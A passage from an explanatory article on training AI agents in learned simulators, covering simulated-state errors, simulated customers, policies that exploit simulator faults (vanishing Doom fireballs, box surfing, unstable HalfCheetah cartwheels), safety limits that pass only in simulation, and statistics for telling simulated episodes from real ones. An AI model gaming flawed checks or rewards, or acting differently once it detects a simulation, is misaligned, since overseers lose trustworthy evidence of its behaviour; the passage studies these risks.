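Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that displays a file called report.txt at turn 1 and deletes it at turn 3. The simulated terminal prints nothing after the deletion, as a real one would. If the agent tries to display the file again at turn 13, a real terminal would report that no such file exists. The language model playing the terminal prints the report instead, because its record contains the full text from turn 1, while the only trace of the deletion is one short command with no output.

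This fault could teach an agent not to check its work. Suppose that in reality the agent deletes the wrong copy of a file 5% of the time, and that checking afterwards always reveals the mistake in time to fix it. Checking then raises its success rate from 95% to 100%. Suppose also that the simulator's grader passes any episode with a deletion command and no error message, so an agent that never checks succeeds every time. If the agent checks, it sees the deleted file reappear in 20% of episodes, and in half of those it runs out of turns trying to delete it again. Its success rate in the simulator is therefore 90%, and training favours the agent that doesn't check.

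The agent might instead learn to repeat an action whenever its effect seems to be missing. This is harmless when the action is deleting a file, but a repeated refund costs the shop money. A simulator can also have the opposite fault and confirm whatever the agent meant to do. Checks then never find a problem and only use up turns, so the agent again learns to skip them.

### How often simulated state goes wrong

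*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can keep an environment's state correct for even one step. Each model received the complete current state, the tool's program code and the agent's call, and had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The researchers compared both with the result of running the code. The 400 test cases came from 167 environments, and none required the model to remember anything.

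When a call should change nothing, all seven models left the state alone in at least 97.5% of cases. They did much worse when something had to change. DeepSeek-V3.2's results were:

| Changes required | Reply exactly right | Resulting state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

With three to six changes, the reply must have been right and the state wrong in at least 68% of cases. An agent would see no sign of the error until a later reply depended on the wrong entry. The state scores may exaggerate the problem, because they require an exact match and some entries may depend on the computer's clock, which the model could not always work out from its inputs. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Liu, Hui and colleagues report that a small model of 4 billion parameters, trained specifically for this task, beat all seven models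 on the state score.

Errors also accumulate over longer episodes. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words across a passage. Both kinds passed about 96% of checks on the state in the first five turns. After turn 25, the ordinary models passed 89.4% and the masked diffusion models passed 91.7%.

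*From Word to World* (2025) tests consistency by replaying the actions an agent took in the simulator in the original environment to see whether they still work. A simulator fine-tuned on three text games scored 96%, 91% and 92%. The simulator drifted more in open-ended settings. In one of these, it scored only 56% with a GPT-4o agent, but starting each episode from real search results raised the score to nearly 100%. Weaker agents also caused more drift, because they took odd actions that the training data did not cover.

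One remedy is to store the state in a record outside the conversation. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system with a rule that the record may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool with write permission created. The model playing the tools must follow the record, so it should not return an account that isn't there. But a language model maintains the record and receives the rule as a written instruction, which it may fail to follow.

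Trace2Env, a system by Long and colleagues, separates how the environment generally behaves, what is true in this episode, and what has happened so far, which an ordinary prompt mixes together. In the deletion example, it would record at turn 3 that report.txt is gone. The model proposes each change to the state, and separate software checks the proposal against the recorded rules before accepting it. In two text games, the agent's actions remained valid in the original environment more often than with ordinary prompting. The system treats anything missing from its record as unknown, so the model still has to guess about a file that nobody has mentioned.

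The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a more thorough solution, AWM, which stores each environment's state in a real database and turns tool calls into database queries, so a deleted record stays deleted. However, a person or model must first write the database and its queries, which is part of the work that developers hoped to avoid.

### Do agents trained this way work elsewhere?

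Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that a training environment need not be perfectly realistic, as long as it provides varied and informative experience in which actions have sensible consequences. They tested this with DreamGym, whose simulator is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on recorded episodes to reason about an action's effect before writing the next state. It looks up similar past episodes as a guide and also generates new tasks, favouring variations on tasks the agent completes about half the time.

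They trained agents based on three small language models and tested them in the original versions of three benchmarks: WebShop (a mock online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena (imitations of ordinary websites). The table gives the average success rate over the three models and two training algorithms.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment, 80,000 steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
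| Simulator only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulator, then 5,000 steps in the original | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Training only in the simulator nearly matched training in the original environment on WebShop, but did worse on ALFWorld in all six comparisons. Combining the two did at least as well on average as training in the original environment, with one sixteenth as many steps in that environment. This is the strongest evidence in defence of imperfect simulators. But the simulator had learned from real recordings, so the middle row does not represent training without real data.

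The WebArena result is weaker than it looks. WebArena is hard to reset and to run at scale, which puts agents that train in it directly at a disadvantage. The paper's text also gives success rates above 30% for agents trained only in the simulator, but its detailed results show 9.1% to 14.5%.

Further tests support the idea that variety matters as well as accuracy. Removing the invented tasks lowered success on WebShop from 63.9% to 57.3%, while removing the simulator's reasoning lowered it to 55.8%. Agents trained on one of the two web benchmarks did well on the other, but their performance dropped sharply on household tasks.

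Li and colleagues found a case in which an agent learned more from training in a simulator than in the original environment. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on invented examples of office work, then trained it further on tasks with a single application. One copy practised in the original OfficeBench environment. The other practised in a simulator where OpenAI's o4-mini both wrote the environment's replies and judged success, so an agent could learn to do whatever o4-mini would judge a success. They then tested both copies in the original environment on tasks with two or three applications.

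| Further practice | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Original environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages helped. When an agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the original program returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini returned one saying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. This counts as an error if the simulator is meant to match the original replies, but it showed the agent what to fix. The explanation rests on one example, and the two set-ups also differed in who judged success. The lead may also be small, since the two-application scores are consistent with a test of 51 tasks, in which case the copies differed by only two tasks.

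In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues trained models to imitate whole recorded episodes. Training on invented episodes worked about as well as training on the same number from the original environments on two sets of benchmarks, and better on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Using more invented episodes improved results further. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the episodes, including the agent's side, so some of this benefit probably comes from the strength of those models. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* also reports gains of up to 47 percentage points in its transfer tests.

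These results show that an agent can learn useful skills from a simulator that gets many details wrong. They do not rule out that it also learned something harmful, because the benchmarks mainly measure task completion. An agent that skips its checks might score almost as well if the benchmark's tools rarely fail. The "original environment" in these experiments is also a coded benchmark rather than a live business. In τ²-bench even the customer is a language model, so agents that transfer to it are still being tested in a simulation.

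### Simulated customers and real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, an earlier version of that benchmark, with 451 people. They used the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, for 165 tasks that involved changing flights or returning purchases. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

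The simulated customers were easier to help. They tended to give all the relevant details at the start, whereas a person might only say that they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Four models built specifically to imitate people or users gave the agent a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues think the lower rate reflects these models' trouble following their role instructions rather than realism.

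The success rates above depend on an automatic check of the final database, and asking the customers might have given a different result. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The ratings and the check disagree partly because a customer can be satisfied with a correct refusal, or unaware that the agent has changed the wrong record. Replacing the simulated customer with a person therefore fixes only one part of the test.

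Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at how the gap varies with the task and the user. They chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, with three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They measured the gap as

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|$$

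where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. Taking absolute values prevents an overestimate on one level from cancelling an underestimate on another.

The simulated success rate averaged 50% over the six difficulty levels by design, close to the 45.2% with American participants. These averages hide much of the gap because differences in opposite directions cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, its success rate with Americans was 39.0%. The average absolute gap, which avoids this cancellation, was 15.1 points.

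Some of this pattern could be chance. Seshadri and colleagues assigned each task to a difficulty level after five simulated runs. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, which would make the task look harder than it is. Rerunning the same simulated customers would show how much of the gap remains.

Comparisons between groups of users do not have this problem, because everyone worked from the same pool of tasks. Among Americans, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The average absolute gap between simulated and real users was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared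 with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. For participants aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would miss that the agent serves some people worse than others.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues sampled 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Real users more often caused the failure, for instance through a misunderstanding. A developer working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and might neglect how well it handles a confused customer.

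Both studies paid people to act out written instructions, and these participants may behave differently from customers who have lost real money. Neither study trained the agent, so the results show how simulated customers distort a test, but not what an agent learns from training on thousands of them.

Making simulated customers more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons between agents, and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

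## Policies that exploit simulator errors

An agent trained on thousands of conversations with simulated customers could learn which customer habits lead to a recorded success, including habits that real customers don't have. Relying on those habits would be simulator exploitation, in which a policy gains reward from a simulator's errors.

### What counts as exploitation

A policy can fail in reality without having exploited a simulator error. If simulated berries swing less than real ones, a policy trained on them may never learn to follow a moving stem, and so may miss some stems in the greenhouse. This is an ordinary transfer failure, because the simulated berries would have swung too little whatever the arm did. By contrast, an arm exploits the simulator if it learns to grip by pushing its simulated fingers partly through the stem. The arm's own actions cause the error, and the grip would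 stop working if someone corrected the simulator.

Reward misspecification is a separate problem, in which the reward is wrong even in the real system. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a developer named Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded the agent for every screen that looked different from earlier ones, hoping this would make it explore. Instead it stayed in the starting town, where animated flowers and water kept producing new screens. The agent was playing the actual game, so a more accurate simulator could not have helped. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

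Some exploits are hard to classify as flaws in the reward or in the simulator. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2020, the simulated playground had no edges, and the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run away behind it forever. Whether to blame the reward or the simulator depends on which real setting the simulator is supposed to copy, because the trick would also work on a real endless plain but a fence would stop it in a real playground. Baker and colleagues changed both, adding boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues count the case as a flaw in the environment but say it could have gone in either category.

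### Why the winner's score is too high

Exploitation can begin without any training, simply because a developer picks the policy that scores best. Suppose a developer has 1,000 policies, each truly worth 50 points. The simulator misjudges each one by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 45 and 55. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed errors lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to be worth about

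$$50 + 3.24 \times 5 \approx 66$$

although it is no better than the others. The simulator is right on average, and the overestimate of 16 points comes entirely from choosing the maximum.

If the errors came from luck, such as an easy set of starting positions, running the winner again from new positions would expose the mistake, because it would score about 50. But an error in the simulator's physics recurs whenever this policy runs in this simulator, so the winner scores 66 every time.

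The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the simulator overrated every policy by the same 10 points, the ranking would be correct and choosing the top policy would add no further error. Similar policies usually share some of their errors, so 1,000 slight variations on one grasp would inflate the winner's score less than 1,000 unrelated policies would.

Training goes further than choosing from a fixed list, because it changes the policies. The simulated value is the real value plus an error $\delta$ that depends on the policy:

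$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \delta(\pi)$$

The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it reinforces a one-point increase in $\delta$ just as strongly as a one-point increase in the real value. Suppose again that a simulator is wrong only when the gripper presses against a support wire, and that it gives the arm one extra point at each such step. A policy that presses against the wire by accident in 1% of the steps in a 300-step attempt gains 3 false points. If training leads the policy to press against the wire at every step, the policy gains 300.

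Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward at each step is a measure of the simulator's error at that step. Methods that can learn a task such as picking berries can therefore, in principle, also learn to find a simulator's faults. Ordinary training differs in that it steers the policy only toward errors that raise its score.

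### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

In the best-known example from a learned simulator, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom entirely inside a network's simulations. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, which the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

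Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second, with a memory of earlier steps, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable parameters. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied these parameters and favoured the versions that survived longest in the simulation.

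In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting during some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. No such move exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The agent could reach situations unlike the recorded ones, where the simulator's predictions were wrong. It also received the simulator's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees, and this helped it find movements that disrupted the simulation.

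To address this, they made the simulator more random. The second network produces a probability distribution for each new picture and draws a sample from it. A setting called temperature controls how widely the samples vary. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in the real game. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the spread across episodes.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the game |
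|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The simulated score in the first row is very misleading, but probably not because the agent exploited the simulator. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, because the sampling always chose the most likely kind of future, which never included a new fireball. Almost any policy would have earned a near-perfect score in simulation, so the agent had nothing to learn and did about as well in the actual game as random play. By the distinction above, this is an ordinary transfer failure. The vanishing fireballs were exploitation because they depended on how the agent moved.

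At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the game than in the simulator, where fireballs moved less predictably and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. A trick that works only when the simulator behaves in one exact way is less effective when its behaviour varies. At 1.30, the simulated and real scores nearly matched, but the agent survived a third less time in the game than the one trained at 1.15. Choosing the temperature with the smallest gap would therefore have produced a worse agent. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature because they could test every agent in the game, where dying does no harm.

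### Exploits in hand-written engines

Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. After Baker and colleagues fenced in the play area, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Later the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it across the floor to the shelter, which worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The game ran in MuJoCo, the same physics engine used for the strawberry arm.

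In Zhang, Rajan and colleagues' *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for forward speed in the hand-written simulator MuJoCo. The agent planned its movements with a learned simulator, made up of several neural networks that predicted what MuJoCo would do next. After every trial, it added the new data to its records and retrained the networks. A program chose settings that experts usually adjust by hand, such as how far ahead the agent plans.

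With these settings, the HalfCheetah stopped running and began turning cartwheels (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, 2021). Each cartwheel added speed until MuJoCo could no longer compute the motion and warned that the simulation was unstable. This failure is evidence that the policy exploited a simulator error, because no real machine can go so fast that its position becomes undefined. The cartwheels alone don't prove exploitation, since a real machine might also move fast that way and the reward was only for speed.

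The HalfCheetah agent shows how an exploitable error can carry over from one simulator to another that is trained to copy it. The agent's networks learned to imitate MuJoCo, and regular retraining corrected their predictions in the states the agent visited. This narrowed the surrogate-to-solver gap but not the solver-to-reality gap, which included the instability. For a developer who wanted a runner that worked in the real world, a more accurate copy of MuJoCo would also have reproduced its faults more accurately.

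Policies can learn to exploit errors in both kinds of simulator, but the simulators differ in where the errors are and how one can fix them. Baker and colleagues could identify the rule that allowed box riding, and a programmer can change such a rule. The fault that made fireballs vanish was spread over the network's 1.7 million parameters, and the usual repair is to collect more data and retrain, which may create new errors elsewhere. A learned simulator's weakness outside its data also matters more here, because a policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by acting differently, which takes it towards situations the data don't cover.

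### The argument from stronger optimisation

These cases suggest a general argument that a simulator becomes less trustworthy as the optimiser (the method used to search for a good policy) gets stronger. The argument has four premises.

1. The simulator overrates some policies.
2. A stronger optimiser examines more policies, or stranger ones, and keeps the one with the highest simulated score.
3. The higher a policy's simulated score, the more of its points tend to come from error.
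4. Nobody corrects the simulator during the search.

It follows that the stronger the optimiser, the more the winner's score overstates its real value.

The first premise holds for practically any simulator, and the second is close to a definition of stronger optimisation. The third is the most open to doubt. It fails if the errors can never be large, as in a simulator that meets the policy-value criterion for every policy the optimiser could reach. But the simulation lemma guarantees that a simulator meets this criterion only if one-step errors are small everywhere, which data from a few recorded behaviours cannot establish.

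The policy that scores highest in the simulator can still be good, even though the simulator overrates it. Suppose the policies' real values vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation. On average, half of the top policy's simulated lead over the mean is then real. Searching more policies increases the overestimate, but it also finds a better policy.

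The results change if a few policies trigger a severe fault in the simulator. The last column of the table adds one policy in 10,000 that scores 200 in the simulator but is worth nothing in reality.

| Policies searched | Winner's simulated score, no severe fault | Winner's real value, no severe fault | Winner's real value, with severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 61.5 | 55.6 |
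| 1,000,000 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 0 |

A search over ten policies almost never finds the fault. A search over 1,000 finds it about one time in ten, which cancels most of the benefit of searching further. A search over a million is practically certain to find it, so the strongest optimiser gets the worst result. Whether more optimisation helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the simulator has rare, large errors, and testing typical policies would provide little evidence about that.

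Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 anecdotes that ordinary constraints become less reliable as optimisers become more capable. The HalfCheetah case supports this to some extent, because better settings for an existing method exposed a fault in an engine that researchers had used for years. The anecdotes were collected because the behaviour was surprising, so they show that such exploits occur in many fields but not how often.

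### Short rollouts, fresh data and larger models

One way to limit this problem is to keep simulated episodes short. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used method called MBPO, which starts each rollout from a state recorded in the real environment and stops after a few steps. This leaves little time for the policy to reach situations the data don't cover, or for errors to build up. For agents that plan, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an earlier theoretical argument that a short planning horizon reduces the range of policies an inaccurate model can give rise to. Having fewer possible policies weakens the optimiser in the argument above.

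Short rollouts can still reach any simulator error within a few steps of a recorded state, and the false reward from that error can affect decisions much further away. Most methods with short rollouts use a second network to estimate the value of what happens after the rollout ends. If pressing on the wire earns false reward, this network learns that positions near the wire are valuable, then that positions leading to those are valuable, and so on back to the start of the attempt. The arm can then learn to head for the wire from across the workspace, even though no single rollout covered the whole journey.

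Another reply is to reject the fourth premise and keep correcting the simulator. The developer runs the new policy in the real system, records where the predictions were wrong, retrains the simulator and repeats. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended this loop for harder tasks. An earlier version of the Dreamer agent worked this way in Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and build tools. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained there found diamonds within 100 million steps in the actual game.

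Retraining the simulator removes an exploitable error only after the policy has tried to exploit it in reality. A failed attempt wastes one episode in a game, but in a greenhouse a robot may break its arm before the developer learns that a grip works only in simulation. The optimiser can also find errors to exploit in each retrained simulator, and repeated retraining succeeds only if the remaining exploitable errors run out before the developer's budget for real trials does.

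Fresh data also represent only the place they come from. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit to produce a steady signal. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Although the experiment used no simulator, the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

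Larger and better models make errors rarer. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked a person to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several learned simulators of Minecraft. The person completed 14 in the new model, Dreamer 4, and 5 in the best of the earlier ones, which tended to fill the scene with structures that nobody had built. Size was not the only cause, since Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and the person completed none of the tasks in a model with 1.1 billion. Dreamer 4 also has a much longer memory, at 9.6 seconds.

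The argument still holds if errors become rarer, because the number of faulty policies in a search depends on both how common they are and how many policies the optimiser searches. If a better simulator reduces severe faults from one policy in 10,000 to one in a million, an optimiser that searches 100 times as many policies is as likely to find one as before. Whether simulators improve faster than optimisers is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a game with thousands of hours of recordings and a robot with thirty hours.

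### An agent trained wholly in its world model

Dreamer 4 is the clearest recent evidence that training in a fixed learned simulator can work. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trained the agent inside that model without access to the game. They tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of real Minecraft, each an hour long. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The Dreamer 4 agent also performed better after practicing in the simulator than it had after its imitation stage, with the largest gains on the hardest items. If simulator errors had dominated what the agent learned, practice should have made it worse.

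Several parts of the method keep the agent close to the data, however. Every simulated episode begins from a recorded situation. The training objective also includes a penalty for departing from the imitation policy,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s)\big], \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the agent, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a frozen copy of the imitation policy and KL measures how far the first departs from the second. An action that no human player would take is expensive even if the simulator promises a large reward for it. The agent's training also uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and ignores by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it should also keep a single huge false reward from dominating an update.

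They took precautions against an optimistic simulator as well. The agent learned by imitating recordings of successes, but the world model learned its dynamics from an unselected sample. The network also predicts the next picture without access to the task the agent is attempting. Otherwise the model might learn that an agent told to mine iron usually gets iron, much as video models trained on successful grasps may learn that a closing gripper usually holds something.

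Dreamer 4 therefore supports the claim that a learned simulator can improve a policy when training keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. It does not test what a stronger or less restricted optimiser would do with the same simulator. Items in the simulated inventory sometimes change by themselves, so an agent free to experiment might learn to wait for a stone to turn into something better. Researchers could test this by reducing $\beta$ in stages and comparing success in the simulator with success in the game. If a less restricted optimiser does exploit simulator errors, the simulated score should keep rising after the real one has started to fall.

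The same restriction limits what the agent can achieve. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, so seven successes in 1,000 hours is far below human performance. Relaxing the penalty might help the agent discover better strategies, but the simulator's predictions about them would be less reliable.

### Safety limits that hold only in the simulator

Developers often add safety limits to training, for instance by accepting only policies that damage fewer than one berry in a thousand. A simulator can check only simulated damage, so a policy may satisfy the limit either because it is gentle or because it squeezes berries in a way the simulator doesn't register as damage. If the squeezing grip is faster, a reward for speed favours it.

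Such false passes can outnumber the true ones. Suppose 2% of the fast grips an optimiser tries are gentle enough, and the simulator registers no damage for 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 fast grips, 20 pass because they are gentle and 49 because of the error, so 71% of those that pass are harmful. A stricter limit raises this proportion. If only 5 of the 1,000 grips are gentle enough for the new limit, about 50 still pass through the error, and 91% of the accepted grips are harmful. The number of harmful grips accepted hardly changes, because a grip with no registered damage satisfies any limit.

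When a policy exploits a simulator error to gain reward, the operator usually notices once the policy runs in reality, because the arm picks fewer berries than the simulator predicted. A violated limit can go unnoticed for longer. An arm whose grip bruises fruit under the skin may still pick as many berries as predicted, so the operator learns of the damage only when customers complain.

Software agents face the same problem. A language model simulating an online shop might always ask for confirmation before charging a card. An agent told never to spend money without approval could then learn to press the purchase button to see the final price, because that takes fewer steps than looking it up. This never breaks the rule in the simulator, but on a real site that charges immediately, it would spend the user's money without approval.

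In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert points out that physics prevents robots from using some exploits in the real world. A robot that learned in simulation to ride boxes by pushing on air will stay where it is. But a digital agent may train in the same software it will later use, in which case an exploit found in training also works after release. If an agent learns in a copy of a payment system that two rapid requests produce two refunds, the real system will also issue two refunds. This is not simulator exploitation by the definition used here, because the copy is accurate, and a more faithful simulator would not prevent it. The developer would have to repair the payment system or change what the agent is rewarded for.

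## When a simulation can be told from reality

A policy can exploit a simulator's error whether or not anyone can tell that the setting is simulated. The more simulated and real episodes overlap, the harder they are to tell apart.

### The best possible accuracy

Suppose an observer receives one recorded episode. A coin toss decided whether it came from the real system or from the simulator, and the same policy acted in both. The observer also knows how likely every possible episode $x$ is in reality, $P(x)$, and in the simulator, $Q(x)$. The best guess is then whichever source makes the episode likelier. The guess is wrong when the less likely source produced the episode, so each $x$ adds $\tfrac12\min\{P(x),Q(x)\}$ to the chance of error. Summing over all episodes gives

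$$\text{smallest error} = \tfrac12\sum_x \min\{P(x),Q(x)\} = \tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance used in the simulation lemma, measured here between whole episodes instead of single steps. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the formula for texts by people and by AI, but it holds for any two sources. If a pushed berry comes to rest within a second in 50% of real runs and 70% of simulated ones, the distance is 0.2. An observer who learns only this outcome can correctly judge whether a run was real or simulated at most 60% of the time.

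A simulator's detectability is this best accuracy. It depends on what the observer sees and on the policy, since an arm that never touches a berry reveals little about how berries swing. The trajectory-matching criterion covers every policy of interest, so if a simulator meets it to within $\epsilon$ in total variation, no observer can recognise it with an accuracy above $(1+\epsilon)/2$. Schnell contrasts the interrogator in Turing's imitation game, who can choose the next question, with the reader of a finished essay, who cannot. An agent inside a simulator is like the interrogator, because it can choose the most revealing action.

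The assumption of equal prior odds also matters, because the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common the flagged items are. In Schnell's example, a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of the flags are correct, but if only 1% are AI-written, just 16% of the flags are correct. The share would also fall for a detector of simulated episodes if the archive contained very few of them.

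### Observers who fall short

Nobody knows the real and simulated distributions exactly, and observers differ greatly in how well they tell them apart. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used close-up clips of actions such as cutting and tapping, half of them generated. Ten people identified the source correctly 87.5% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 70.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 55.8%. Newer models may do better, though *Artifact-Bench* (2026) also found the strongest commercial models well behind human experts at judging flaws in generated video. People do not always do well either. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 untrained viewers watched 18 real and 18 generated clips and were right 60% of the time.

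A network trained to tell simulation from reality can find differences that people miss. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most classifiers trained to separate real photographs from lifelike generated ones exceeded 98% accuracy. The classifiers also easily separated the outputs of two generators of similar quality, where people could only guess. But they had trouble separating the outputs of the smallest and largest models of one family (57% to 75% accuracy), which people could tell apart. A low score from one observer therefore doesn't show that another observer would also fail.

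### How weak evidence adds up

An observer who sees many steps can combine small differences. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory of states and actions. The policy and the starting situations are the same in both settings, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and only the dynamics remain:

$$\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

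Each term is the evidence from one step, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Positive terms are evidence that the episode is simulated, and negative terms are evidence that it is real. If simulated steps yield 0.01 nats on average, 1,000 of them yield 10 nats on average. If the odds start even, 10 nats raise the odds that the episode is simulated to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

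A difference of 0.01 nats is very small. It arises, for example, if a measured quantity varies normally from step to step and its simulated average is off by a seventh of a standard deviation. For that case, with independent steps, the figures are:

| Steps | Average evidence | Odds at that average | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 1.01 to 1 | 52.8% |
| 100 | 1 nat | 2.7 to 1 | 76% |
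| 300 | 3 nats | 20 to 1 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 22,000 to 1 | 98.7% |

The strawberry arm takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Runs vary around the average, and about one simulated run in six would give odds below 250 to 1.

The calculation assumes an observer who knows both distributions. One who has to learn them from examples will collect less evidence per step, or even misread it. The calculation also assumes that each step adds new evidence. If a simulated camera gives every picture the same slight tint, and real cameras differ in tint, the first picture contains nearly all the evidence and the next 999 add little. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) similarly warns that the words in one document can't be counted as independent samples. Schnell notes that a longer observation never makes the best possible guess worse, but may not reduce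 the guess's error to zero.

### The classifier two-sample test

A developer who cannot write down either distribution can train a classifier to tell samples from the two apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the general procedure, which would work as follows for a simulator.

1. Record equal numbers of real and simulated episodes, with the same policy and the same kinds of starting situation, and label each one.
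2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing. Episodes should stay whole, because frames from one episode resemble each other and a classifier could succeed by memorising the scene.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining episodes to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the episodes set aside.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance. If the two sources are identical, the accuracy on $n$ test episodes is roughly normal, with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $1/(4n)$. With 1,000 test episodes, a score above 52.6% would occur by luck only one time in twenty.

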